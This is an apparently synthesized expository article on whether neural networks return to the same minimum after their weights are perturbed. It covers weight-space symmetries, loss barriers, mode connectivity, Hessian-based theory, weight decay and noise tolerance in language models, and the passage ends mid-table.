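# Whether neural networks return to the same minimum after their weights are perturbed

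## What counts as returning to the same minimum

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The most common rule, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. In *Theory of Deep Learning II*, Liao and Poggio (2017) studied a small image classifier with 188,810 weights. Those weights define one point in a space with 188,810 dimensions, and training moves that point.

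The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Computing the slope on all the training data at every step is slow, so most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples. Liao and Poggio used batches of 100 images out of 50,000, so one pass through the data, called an epoch, took 500 steps. The batches differ from run to run, so training takes a different path each time. This randomness is called SGD noise. Training normally ends close to a minimum, which is a point or a connected set of points from which no small step lowers the loss.

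Suppose someone perturbs a trained network by adding small random numbers to its weights, then resumes training. Does the network go back to where it was? A related question is whether two networks that learn from the same data in a different order end up in the same place.

The answers to both questions depend heavily on what "the same place" means. Liao and Poggio pictured the loss as a collection of basins and proposed that, after a small perturbation, further training leads back to the bottom of the same basin. They also perturbed four copies of one fully trained network, trained each copy further, and got four different solutions. Both can be true because a basin can have a wide, flat floor that contains many solutions. A network can therefore return to the same basin without returning to the same solution.

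Returning to "the same" minimum can mean returning to the same weights, the same basin, the same outputs on individual examples, or the same internal representation, which is the pattern of the neurons' responses. Each is measured differently, and the results often conflict.

### Different weights, identical outputs

In the strictest sense, a network returns to the same minimum when every weight returns to its old value. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between two networks' weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, computed this distance for many pairs of networks and concluded that it has no clear interpretation. It need not reflect how similarly two networks behave or how the loss varies between them in weight space.

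A network with two neurons is enough to see why. Let the input be a single number $x$ and the output

$$f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x).$$

Network A has $w = (1, 3)$ and $v = (2, -1)$. For $x = 1$ its neurons return 1 and 3, and the output is $2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 3 = -1$. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so $w = (3, 1)$ and $v = (-1, 2)$. Its output is $-1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 1 = -1$, and it gives the same output as A on every other input too. But all four weights differ, and the distance between the two weight vectors is $\sqrt{26}$, about 5.1.

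This is permutation symmetry, and it holds for layers of any width. Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change the output as long as the next layer's incoming weights get the same reordering. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, gives a short proof and counts the equivalent orderings. A layer with $d$ neurons has $d!$ of them, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800, and the counts for different layers multiply.

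ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry, which *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) credits to earlier work by Dinh and colleagues. Multiplying all the weights into a layer by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves the output unchanged. Network A becomes $w = (10, 30)$, $v = (0.2, -0.1)$. But the rescaling changes the curvature, which is how fast the slope of the loss changes in a given direction. Adding 0.1 to $v_1$ used to shift the output at $x = 1$ by 0.1, and now shifts it by 1. With a squared-error loss, the curvature is now a hundred times larger along $v_1$ and a hundred times smaller along $w_1$.

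Saying that a network tolerates noise of size 0.1 is nearly meaningless unless one knows how large the weights are, so experimenters scale the noise to the weights. Liao and Poggio set it to a fixed fraction of the spread of the weights in each layer, between 1% and 25% depending on the experiment. Rescaling a layer then rescales its noise by the same factor, which removes the problem. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) instead scales the noise to the size of the weights at the start of training, so a magnitude of 0.01 is about 1% of the initial weights. If the weights grow or shrink during training, the two methods add different amounts of noise, and a "1% perturbation" in one experiment may not match one in another.

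### The loss barrier

A looser meaning of "same" ignores exact position and asks whether two networks lie in one region of low loss. The standard test blends them. Take two networks with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and move along the straight line between them by mixing each pair of corresponding weights in the proportion $1-\alpha$ to $\alpha$. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along that line, above the weighted average of the losses at its two ends:

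$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_A+\alpha\theta_B\big)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_A)-\alpha L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the loss peaks at 0.9 at the midpoint, the barrier is 0.8. Two networks with a barrier near zero are linearly connected.

Kwok and colleagues apply this formula to the training loss at 11 evenly spaced points. Frankle and colleagues used classification error at 30 points, subtracted the plain mean of the two end values, and treated anything below 2% as no barrier. The plain mean is misleading when the end values differ. If the loss climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 along the line, for example, the plain mean gives a barrier of 0.2, while the weighted average gives zero. Kwok and colleagues note that the choice hardly matters in their experiments because their paired networks have nearly equal losses.

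Two networks can have little or no barrier between them and still be far apart in weight space, so a perturbed network can return to its basin without returning to its original weights. In one of Kwok and colleagues' experiments, a tiny perturbation early in further training left two copies of an image classifier about 39 units apart, with a barrier of 0.00. Frankle and colleagues also found linearly connected networks whose distance from each other was far from zero.

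Conversely, two networks that compute exactly the same function can have a barrier between them solely because their neurons are numbered differently. Halfway between A and B, the weights are $w = (2, 2)$ and $v = (0.5, 0.5)$, so the output at $x = 1$ is 2 instead of −1. If −1 is the correct answer, A and B both have zero squared error on that input, while the midpoint has a squared error of 9.

One remedy is to reorder the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as possible, then measure again. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) presents three algorithms for this, which removed the barrier between large, separately trained ResNets (a common type of image classifier) but did not work for networks with thin layers. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024), however, reports that convolutional networks, which include ResNets, usually stay unconnected even after reordering.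 For networks without a ReLU step, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that a suitable reordering lets a path of zero loss join any two zero-loss solutions, though the path need not be straight.

Reordering algorithms can miss the best match, so Kwok and colleagues treat the barrier after reordering as an upper bound. If the barrier drops sharply, reordering explains most of the original barrier, but if it stays high, either the networks really differ or the search failed.

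A zero barrier is taken as a sign that two networks share a basin because, in a convex (bowl-shaped) region, the loss along a straight line never exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends. A barrier therefore proves that the two networks don't share a convex basin, but a zero barrier doesn't prove that they do. In an L-shaped valley, for example, a straight line from the corner to the end of either arm stays on the valley floor, but a line between the ends of the two arms crosses the hillside. A network at the corner has a zero barrier with a network at either end, yet those two have a barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that reading a zero barrier as "same basin" requires extra assumptions, which they adopt.

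Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, wrote down a fuller definition. Their basin is a convex set of weights, with two parameters $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, that meets three conditions:

- Within the set, the loss differs from its average by at most $\epsilon$ in expectation.
- From the edge of the set, random noise of size $\delta$ lifts the expected loss at least $2\epsilon$ above that average.
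- Continuing past the edge, along the line through two points in the set, by a random distance of scale $\delta$ also lifts it at least $2\epsilon$ above the average.

This definition requires the loss to be nearly constant within the basin and to rise at its edges, whereas the barrier is measured only along a single line within the basin. For two networks trained further from the same starting weights on a set of photographs, $\epsilon$ was 0.0038 on a test error rate that averaged 0.211, so the error varied very little. But the edge was located by extending the line through the two solutions, so even this estimate covers only a small part of the weight space.

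### Why the line has to be straight

If curved paths counted, almost any two trained networks would qualify as being in the same minimum. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights. For VGG-16, an image classifier, trained on the ten-class image collection CIFAR-10, test error reached 90% in the middle of the straight line between two such networks, the rate expected from random guessing.

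They then allowed the path one bend and trained the position of the bend. At each step they picked a random point on the path, computed the slope of the loss there, and moved the bend to lower the loss. Training loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the resulting paths of two straight segments. These paths aren't unique. For VGG-16, the two end networks were 50 units apart, and a second search from a different random seed put the bend 29.6 units from the first.

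Draxler and colleagues independently found the same thing using a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two minima and adjusted each one to lower its loss, moving it only at right angles to the chain so that the networks couldn't all slide into the two minima. For several ResNets and DenseNets (another family of image classifiers), the training loss along the final chain stayed essentially flat and the test error rose slightly. They concluded that the minima probably belong to one connected region of low loss.

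If a minimum can be a connected set of points, and nearly all solutions belong to one such set, then nearly every successfully retrained network has "returned to the same minimum", and the question in the title becomes almost trivial. Yet networks along these paths can make different predictions. When Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of an end network with those of a network 40% of the way along the path, the error fell as much as it did when they combined the two separately trained end networks. Averaging rescaled copies of one network would not have reduced the error. Neyshabur and colleagues restricted their definition to straight lines so that not every solution would count as being in the same minimum.

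### Outputs and internal representation

Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two networks behave alike, since they may fail on different examples. Draxler and colleagues compared the test images that their separately trained ResNets and DenseNets got wrong, and found that the errors of any two networks overlapped by at most 70%.

More accurate networks can disagree on fewer examples, so the number of disagreements should be compared with the maximum possible. Frankle and colleagues did this for pruned networks, from which they had removed most of the weights. Two networks with 11% error on 10,000 test images each get 1,100 wrong, so they can differ on at most 2,200. They differed on about 1,100, or 50% of the maximum. A linearly connected pair with 8.5% error differed on about 350 out of a possible 1,700, or 21%. For pruned networks, sharing a basin therefore went with more similar outputs.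 For unpruned networks, Frankle and colleagues found no relationship between the barrier and the number of disagreements, which is a good reason not to infer one from the other.

The fourth meaning is that two networks respond internally to the same inputs in similar ways, which centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures. For each network, CKA takes one layer's responses to, say, 1,000 images and computes how similar the response to each image is to the response to every other image. It then scores how well the two resulting tables of similarities match, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. Renumbering the neurons doesn't change these tables, so a high score can't show that two networks share a basin. Kwok and colleagues report the score as an angle, where zero means identical representations. Even their pairs with a zero barrier had an angle above zero.

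Neyshabur and colleagues applied all four kinds of measure to two pairs of ResNet-50 classifiers for chest X-rays. One pair started from the same weights, pre-trained on everyday photographs, and the other from random weights.

| Measure | Pair from the same pre-trained weights | Pair from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 200 | 255 |
| Barrier on the straight line | none | clear |
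| Mistakes on individual images | similar | different |
| CKA, early layer | 0.82 | 0.009 |
| CKA, last layer group | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Distance barely distinguishes the two pairs here, while their CKA in the early layer differs by a factor of more than ninety. On a set of clip-art images, distance distinguished them easily (178 against 822), so its usefulness varies with the task. The pair with no barrier has a CKA of only 0.16 in the last group of layers, so two networks can share a basin and make similar mistakes but still represent their inputs quite differently near the output.

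## Theory: which part of a perturbation gradient descent undoes

A random perturbation moves a trained network's weights in many directions at once. Near a minimum, further training quickly removes the part of the perturbation along steep directions but can leave the part along flat directions indefinitely.

### Steep and flat directions

Take one direction through a minimum, and let $x$ be the distance from the minimum along it. Near the minimum the loss is roughly $L_{\min}+\tfrac12 hx^2$, where $h$ is the curvature in that direction, so the slope is $hx$. If the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous, then

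$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-hx,\qquad x(t)=x(0)\,e^{-ht}.$$

Time $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. With $h=2$, the displacement falls to 1% of its initial size in 2.3 time units, while with $h=0$ it never shrinks.

In a real network, the slope along one weight usually depends on the displacements of other weights. The eigenvectors of the Hessian $H$ are perpendicular directions along which displacements evolve independently, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures in those directions. The shrinking factor for the whole displacement becomes $e^{-Ht}$. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, start from this formula and point out that the factor is $e^0=1$ in a direction of zero curvature, so training leaves the displacement along it unchanged.

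Actual training takes finite steps. One step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement by $1-\eta h$, so the displacement shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. For positive $h$, that means $\eta<2/h$. Above this limit, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. All directions share the same learning rate, so the direction with the largest curvature sets the limit. If that curvature is 1,000, the learning rate has to stay below 0.002. Even just below that limit, a direction with curvature 0.001 needs about 2.3 million steps to shrink a displacement to 1% of its original size.

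A model with two weights shows all of this. Let the loss be

$$L(w_1,w_2)=\tfrac12\,(w_1+w_2-2)^2 .$$

Every point on the line $w_1+w_2=2$ has zero loss. Suppose training stops at $(1,1)$ and a perturbation then moves the weights to $(1.3,1.1)$, where the loss is 0.08. The displacement $(0.3,0.1)$ is the sum of $(0.2,0.2)$, which changes $w_1+w_2$, and $(0.1,-0.1)$, which does not. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is $w_1+w_2-2$, so gradient descent always changes both by the same amount. It removes $(0.2,0.2)$ and ends at $(1.1,0.9)$.

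The curvature is 2 along the direction $(1,1)$ and 0 along $(1,-1)$, so gradient descent converges only if the learning rate is below 1. At 0.5, a single step removes the part of the perturbation along $(1,1)$. At exactly 1, the weights alternate between $(1.3,1.1)$ and $(0.9,0.7)$. No learning rate brings them back to $(1,1)$, but the new solution is linearly connected to the old one, since the loss is zero along the straight line between them.

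With weight decay, every perturbation eventually disappears, including its flat part. Adding the penalty $\tfrac12\cdot 0.01\cdot(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the loss raises the curvature by 0.01 in every direction, so no direction is completely flat and the minimum becomes unique, at about $(0.995,0.995)$. Shrinking the steep part to 1% still takes about 2.3 time units, but the flat part needs about 460. Someone who retrains for 10 time units after the perturbation will find the loss almost fully restored and the weights near $(1.09,0.90)$, with 90% of the flat part still there. This experiment would seem to show that the weights don't return to the minimum, even though they would with more training.

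### Directions that the training data never touch

The flat direction in this example comes from the data. The model is linear: it multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. It has one training example, with input $(1,1)$ and target 2. For a linear model with many examples $x_n$ and targets $y_n$, the slope of the square loss is

$$\nabla L(w)=\sum_n (w\cdot x_n-y_n)\,x_n .$$

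In a linear model, the gradient of the loss is a sum of terms, each of which is a number times a training input. Each step of gradient descent is therefore a combination of training inputs, so it never changes the part of the weight vector that is perpendicular to all of them. A model with more weights than training examples always has such perpendicular directions. The same is true of SGD, because each batch contains only training inputs.

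Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018) note in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* that gradient descent on a linear model therefore ends at the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point. In the example, $(1.1,0.9)$ is the point on the line nearest to $(1.3,1.1)$. This endpoint depends only on the starting point and the data, so reshuffling the batches cannot change it, as long as training reaches zero loss on all the examples together. This result does not cover training on separate datasets one after another.

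The directions that gradient descent leaves unchanged can still affect outputs on other data. The original and retrained models both fit the training example perfectly, but given the input $(1,-1)$, the original returns 0 and the retrained one returns 0.2.

However, the argument holds only if the updates use plain gradients. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. This divisor differs from weight to weight, so the overall step need not be a combination of training inputs.

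The argument also holds only if the inputs stay fixed. In 2002 the physicists van Leeuwen and Wemmenhove analysed a network of on-off neurons that learns a set of patterns by a linear rule. Without noise, the network's final weights depend on its initial ones, but if the patterns contain random errors, however rare, the expected final weights no longer depend on the initial values of the adjustable weights. The noise adds a term that shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, which is weight decay. Similarly, in the two-weight model, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input number adds exactly the penalty $\tfrac12\cdot0.01\cdot(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the average loss.

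Weak input noise erases the effect of the initial weights slowly. Van Leeuwen and Wemmenhove simulated 128 neurons learning 16 patterns and found that the weights settled in 50 steps without noise. With noise, the number of steps needed to settle grew without limit as the noise was reduced towards zero. A model with nearly clean inputs can therefore appear settled long before its weights stop depending on their initial values.

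### From linear models to networks

*Theory IIIb* (Poggio, Liao and colleagues, 2018) shows that a deep network also behaves like a linear model near a solution that fits the training data exactly under the square loss. In this linear model, each input is replaced by the gradient of the network's output on that input with respect to the weights. With $N$ examples and one output each, the Hessian is a sum of $N$ rank-one terms, so at most $N$ independent directions are steep and the rest are flat.

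That count guarantees flat directions only when the weights outnumber the conditions they have to satisfy. Liao and Poggio's classifier has 188,810 weights, but its 50,000 training images, with ten outputs each, can impose up to 500,000 conditions. Language models usually train on 20 or more tokens (word fragments) per weight. ReLU networks have some exactly flat directions regardless, because their rescaling symmetry creates one for each neuron.

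In a deep network, the set of zero-loss solutions is generally curved. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, assume that the solutions form a smooth surface and that the loss curves upward in every direction off it. They prove that after a tiny displacement from a point on the surface, gradient descent still removes the steep part of the displacement, which is at right angles to the surface, and keeps the flat part, which lies along it. Formally, the derivative of the map from starting point to endpoint is the orthogonal projection onto the surface's tangent space.

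Oymak and Soltanolkotabi give a weaker guarantee for displacements that are not tiny. It depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all training outputs with respect to all weights. The Jacobian's singular values measure how strongly a change in the weights can move the outputs. If these values stay between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in a ball around the starting weights, and the Jacobian varies by at most $\alpha^2/2\beta$ within that ball, then gradient descent with a small enough learning rate reaches zero loss. It travels no further than $4\beta/\alpha$ times the distance from the starting weights to the nearest zero-loss solution.

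Their theorem concerns training from an initial point, which can be a perturbed network. The required ball has a radius of $4/\alpha$ times the error in the outputs, so the conditions are easier to meet when the perturbation causes less error. The nearest solution is at most one perturbation-length away, since the original solution is at that distance. If $\beta$ is ten times $\alpha$, the network therefore ends within 41 perturbation-lengths of its old weights. This bound is loose, and even the sharper version, which requires a smaller learning rate, only reduces it to 11. The theorem rules out long paths through weight space but does little to show whether the network returns to the same solution.

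Belrose and Scherlis measured how well the linear picture describes a whole training run. They trained networks with one hidden layer and 4,810 weights on small images of handwritten digits, and computed how each final weight depends on each initial weight. Training left displacements of the initial weights almost unchanged along about 3,000 directions, shrank them along about 750, and magnified them along about 500.

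They then displaced the weights and retrained. The linear prediction held for displacements up to size 1,000 along a typical unchanged direction, but broke down between 0.1 and 1 along the most strongly magnified direction. Altering the final weights along the unchanged directions had almost no effect on predictions for test digits, but it affected predictions for white-noise images about as much as altering them along other directions did. This matches the $(1,-1)$ input above.

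Their displacements came at the start of training, when the loss can curve downward. On a convex loss, gradient descent with a stable step never magnifies a displacement, so a perturbation made close to a network's minimum should mainly shrink or persist. Most directions were also unchanged in a larger image classifier with 61,706 weights. Neither network is close to the size of a modern language model.

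### Repeated perturbations

If gradient descent leaves the flat part of a perturbation in place, the flat parts of repeated perturbations should accumulate. Poggio and colleagues proposed adding a small random perturbation to a converged network, running gradient descent until the training error is zero again, and repeating. For the square loss, they predicted that each round of training would restore the weights' components in steep directions, while the components in flat directions would take a random walk. The training error would return to zero each time, but the weights would grow and the test error would rise.

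In the two-weight example, suppose each perturbation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight. After 100 rounds, $w_1+w_2$ is still 2, but the typical distance from $(1,1)$ has reached $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$, for instance at $(1.71,0.29)$. The drift is a random walk, so this distance grows with the square root of the number of rounds, more and more slowly but without limit. Weight decay limits this growth. With decay of 0.01 and 10 time units of training per round, the typical displacement along the flat direction levels off at about 0.21.

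Poggio and colleagues perturbed and retrained a linear model and a five-layer image classifier, and the results broadly agreed with the prediction. Weight growth is weaker evidence in the classifier than in the linear model, because they trained the classifier with cross-entropy loss, which makes weights grow even without perturbations.

### Square loss and exponential-type losses

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the network's outputs become more confident. The simplest loss of this kind is the exponential loss, $\sum_n e^{-y_n\,w\cdot x_n}$, with labels $y_n$ of +1 or −1. Once a linear classifier gets every training label right, scaling up its weights always lowers this loss, so no finite weights minimize it.

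Soudry, Hoffer and Srebro proved that the length of the weight vector instead grows like the logarithm of time, while its direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, which separates the two classes with the widest possible gap. The starting point does not affect this limit. As under the square loss, gradients do not change the components of the weights outside the span of the data. But a classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of its weights, and a fixed component affects that direction less as the vector gets longer.

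The direction of the weights gradually loses its dependence on the starting point, but too slowly for any real training run to show much of the effect. Suppose there is a single training example with input $(1,1)$ and label +1, so that the loss is $e^{-(w_1+w_2)}$, and the weights start at $(1.3,1.1)$. The difference $w_1-w_2$ stays at 0.2, while the sum grows as $\ln(e^{2.4}+2t)$. Halving the ratio of difference to sum takes about 55 time units, cutting it to a tenth takes 13 billion, and cutting it to a hundredth takes about $10^{104}$.

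Poggio and colleagues set out to extend the result to deep networks using the Hartman–Grobman theorem. The theorem applies near an equilibrium with no flat directions, where a continuous and reversible deformation turns the paths of the nonlinear system into those of its linear approximation. It doesn't apply directly here because overparametrised networks have flat directions and exponential-type losses have no finite minimum. They add weight decay of strength $\lambda$, which removes both obstacles, and then let $\lambda$ shrink towards zero. They conclude that, near a given minimum, each layer converges, up to scale, to the solution of smallest norm, whatever its initial weights.

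The deformation preserves too little to support that conclusion. It preserves the numbers of shrinking and growing directions, but not necessarily speeds or lengths. With decay of 0.01, the two-weight example deforms into a system in which both curvatures equal 1 and the whole perturbation vanishes at one rate. If we treat those two systems as equivalent, we can't distinguish 2.3 time units from 460. A solution of smallest norm also need not remain one after the deformation, since norms are lengths.

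In the two-weight example, the flat part eventually disappears for every positive $\lambda$, but the time this takes is proportional to $1/\lambda$. It is 46,000 time units at $\lambda=0.0001$ and infinite at $\lambda=0$. So as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the endpoints do not approach the endpoint without decay. Poggio and colleagues accept this for the square loss, where they say the solution depends on the path. For exponential-type losses, they argue that the weights grow until the flat part is negligible. Their growth calculation covers a single training example and layers of equal norm, and in it each layer grows more slowly than a one-layer model does. The flat part would then take even longer to become negligible than in the example above.

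The theorem also requires smooth neurons, which ReLUs are not. Poggio and colleagues replace them with polynomial approximations and conjecture that the smoothness condition is a technicality. In the appendix, they also conjecture that the normalised weights converge from any starting point. Even if both conjectures are true, the result is local. A deep network has several maximum-margin solutions, one for each global minimum, and the starting point can still determine which one training approaches. Their analysis makes it plausible that training a deep classifier slowly undoes some displacements along flat directions within one region, but it doesn't establish that the final weights are independent of the starting point.

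### Slow drift among zero-loss solutions

So far, nothing in the training data has moved the weights along a flat direction. SGD noise can move them along one, even when the noise has no component in that direction. Li and colleagues worked out how this happens when the learning rate is close to zero.

A slightly different two-weight model shows the mechanism. Let the output be the product $w_1w_2$ and the target 1, so that the zero-loss solutions form the curve $w_2=1/w_1$. This curve is the floor of a valley that varies in width. The curvature across the valley is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which equals 4.25 at $(2,0.5)$ and 2 at $(1,1)$, so the valley is wider at $(1,1)$. Label noise adds a fresh random error to the target at every step, which makes the weights jitter across the valley and keeps them off the floor most of the time. The same displacement raises the loss more where the valley is narrower,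 so the average slope pushes the weights towards the wider part, and they drift to $(1,1)$. Physicists call such a noise-driven push an entropic force.

With learning rate $\eta$, the weights settle into the valley in about $1/\eta$ steps and drift along it over about $1/\eta^2$ steps, which for $\eta=0.01$ is on the order of 100 and 10,000 steps. The formula Li and colleagues derive for label noise also gives a rate for the product model. With $\eta=0.1$ and label errors of $\pm0.1$, a small displacement from $(1,1)$ along the curve shrinks to 37% of its size in about 10,000 steps, compared with about five steps for a displacement across the valley.

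Noise can therefore undo a perturbation that plain gradient descent would keep, but only if the valley varies in width and the noise persists. In the first two-weight example, the curvature is the same everywhere along the line, so label noise produces no drift. If a network fits every example exactly under the square loss, every batch has zero slope and ordinary SGD stops moving. Even when both conditions hold, the drift leads towards flatter solutions, which may not include the one the network occupied before the perturbation.

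Li and colleagues also analyse noise of equal strength in all directions, which produces a random walk along the surface of solutions combined with a push towards lower curvature. Poggio and colleagues' repeated perturbations resemble this kind of noise, so the weights of a deep network perturbed this way should not wander entirely at random. Leaving the valley for another basin is much harder. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, under general conditions, it takes SGD a number of steps exponential in $1/\eta$.

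### Weight decay as forgetting

Weight decay acts on flat directions whatever the shape of the valley, and its speed follows from two settings. The standard optimizer for language models is AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, each step is

$$w_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1}-\eta\,u_t ,$$

where $u_t$ is Adam's rescaled gradient. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, observed that this makes the current weights a moving average of past updates. Each further step multiplies the contribution of an old update by $1-\eta\lambda$. After $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps about 37% of it is left, and after 4.6 times as many steps about 1%. Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, describe the same quantity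 as the optimizer's memory in the weights.

| Setting | Learning rate | Weight decay | Memory time (steps) | Steps until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-weight example | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 4,600 |
| Small language model, peak learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.1 | 16,700 | 77,000 |
| Same model, final learning rate | 0.00006 | 0.1 | 167,000 | 770,000 |
| Very low learning rate, as in some fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 4,600,000 |

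The two learning rates for the small language model are the ones Wang and Aitchison used at the start and end of its training. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.1 as the usual weight decay for language models. The last row is an illustration, and it suggests that weight decay erases almost nothing during short fine-tuning at a low learning rate.

Because the learning rate changes during training, the share of the initial weights that survives is the product of the factors $1-\eta_t\lambda$ over all steps. If the learning rate averages 0.0003 over 100,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% survives. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) measured which memory time gives language models the lowest loss. The best memory time falls from roughly the whole run at one token per weight to about 1% of the run at 1,000 tokens per weight. In a well-tuned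 model trained on 1,000 tokens per weight, the initial weights therefore contribute practically nothing directly to the final weights.

Early training can still affect such a model after the early updates themselves have faded completely, because those updates determined which ones came next. Bergsma and colleagues warn in a footnote in both papers that the moving-average view treats the updates as given, when each update depends on the weights at that moment.

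An example with one weight shows this. Let the loss be $\tfrac14(w^2-1)^2$, with minima at 1 and −1, and add weight decay of 0.01, which moves them to about 0.995 and −0.995. Gradient descent from 0.1 ends at 0.995, and from −0.1 it ends at −0.995. After 1,000 time units, weight decay has shrunk the direct contribution of the initial value by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Yet the weight still has its initial sign, and more training won't change it, because at either minimum the gradient of the loss exactly cancels the decay's pull towards zero.

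The difference between two runs is a better guide to forgetting than the age of their updates. For gradient descent with weight decay, one step multiplies a small difference between two runs by about

$$1-\eta\,(h+\lambda),$$

where $h$ is the curvature of the loss without the penalty, along the direction in which the runs differ. The moving-average view keeps $\lambda$ and drops $h$. Along a flat direction that is harmless, and the difference fades at the rate set by the decay. But where the loss curves downward more strongly than $\lambda$, the difference grows. In the last example the curvature at $w=0$ is −1, a hundred times stronger than the decay, so two runs on either side of zero move apart.

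Weight decay therefore brings a perturbed network back only if the perturbation leaves it in the same basin. It can restore the balance between a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, because an imbalance raises the penalty. Reordering the neurons leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so weight decay can't restore their original order.

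## Adding noise without retraining: how much disturbance trained weights tolerate

In the simplest perturbation experiment, the experimenter adds random noise to a trained network's weights and measures the loss again without further training. If the noise is small, the curvature of the loss predicts how much the loss rises.

### The expected rise in loss

Start at a minimum $\theta$ and add a displacement $\varepsilon$ whose components are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The slope at the minimum is zero, so the change in loss depends on the Hessian:

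$$L(\theta+\varepsilon)-L(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}\,\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j .$$

Over many draws, the product $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ averages $\sigma^2$ when $i=j$ and zero otherwise. Only the diagonal entries of the Hessian remain, and they add up to the sum of its eigenvalues, the curvatures $h_k$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L]\approx\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\sum_k h_k .$$

Because the noise has mean zero, any slope term would also average out. The formula therefore works even for networks that stop training before they reach a minimum, as large language models usually do.

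Suppose a network has a million weights, and its loss has curvature 10 in 100 directions and is flat in the rest. The curvatures sum to 1,000, so random noise of 0.01 per weight raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\times0.0001\times1{,}000=0.05$. The noise vector is $0.01\times\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=10$ units long. A step of just 0.1 along one steep direction raises the loss by the same amount, $\tfrac12\times10\times0.1^2=0.05$, according to the quadratic formula, which is reasonable for short steps.

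Random noise is mild because it spreads evenly over all directions, so the 100 steep directions receive only one ten-thousandth of its squared length. A deliberately chosen perturbation can lie entirely within those 100 directions. The effect of random noise also varies little between draws. In this example, the rise in loss has a standard deviation of only 0.007, because it adds up small contributions from 100 directions.

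Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, perturbed the weights of three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights each and scored the models on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusing harmful requests. Along random directions, the scores stayed close to their original values up to a certain noise size and then collapsed, and different directions gave nearly identical curves. They then used SGD to search for the most damaging direction of the same length. Along that direction, every score collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

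The paper also derives a bound that holds for any displacement of the weights, chosen or random. If a score between 0 and 1 is averaged over noise of size $\sigma$ per weight, a displacement of length $\Delta$ changes that average by at most $\Delta/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$. This bound is very weak in practice. The paper applies it to the model Qwen2.5-7B with $\sigma=0.003$, where it reaches 1 at $\Delta=0.0075$ and so allows the average score to fall from 1 to 0. Random noise with the same $\sigma$ has a length of about 250, so tolerating that noise guarantees something about chosen displacements only if they are at least about 33,000 times shorter.

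Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower dataset, produced displacements between these extremes. Scores held up about as well along the direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its developer's fine-tuned version as along random directions, but fell sooner along the direction learned from a general set of instructions.

### What width dilutes

If noise of fixed total length $r$ is spread over $N$ weights, then $\sigma^2=r^2/N$, and the expected rise in loss is $\tfrac12r^2$ times the average curvature. If a larger network has ten million weights but the same 100 steep directions, noise of length 10 raises the loss by 0.005 instead of 0.05, because the additional directions are flat and most of the noise lies along them.

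This dilution depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Consider a layer of $d$ neurons, each with $d$ inputs of size about 1 and weights of size about $1/\sqrt d$. Adding independent noise of size $\sigma$ to every weight changes each neuron's weighted sum by about $\sigma\sqrt d$ rather than $\sigma d$, because the errors partly cancel.

| Held fixed as the layer widens | Noise per weight at width 100 | Error per neuron at width 100 | Noise per weight at width 10,000 | Error per neuron at width 10,000 |
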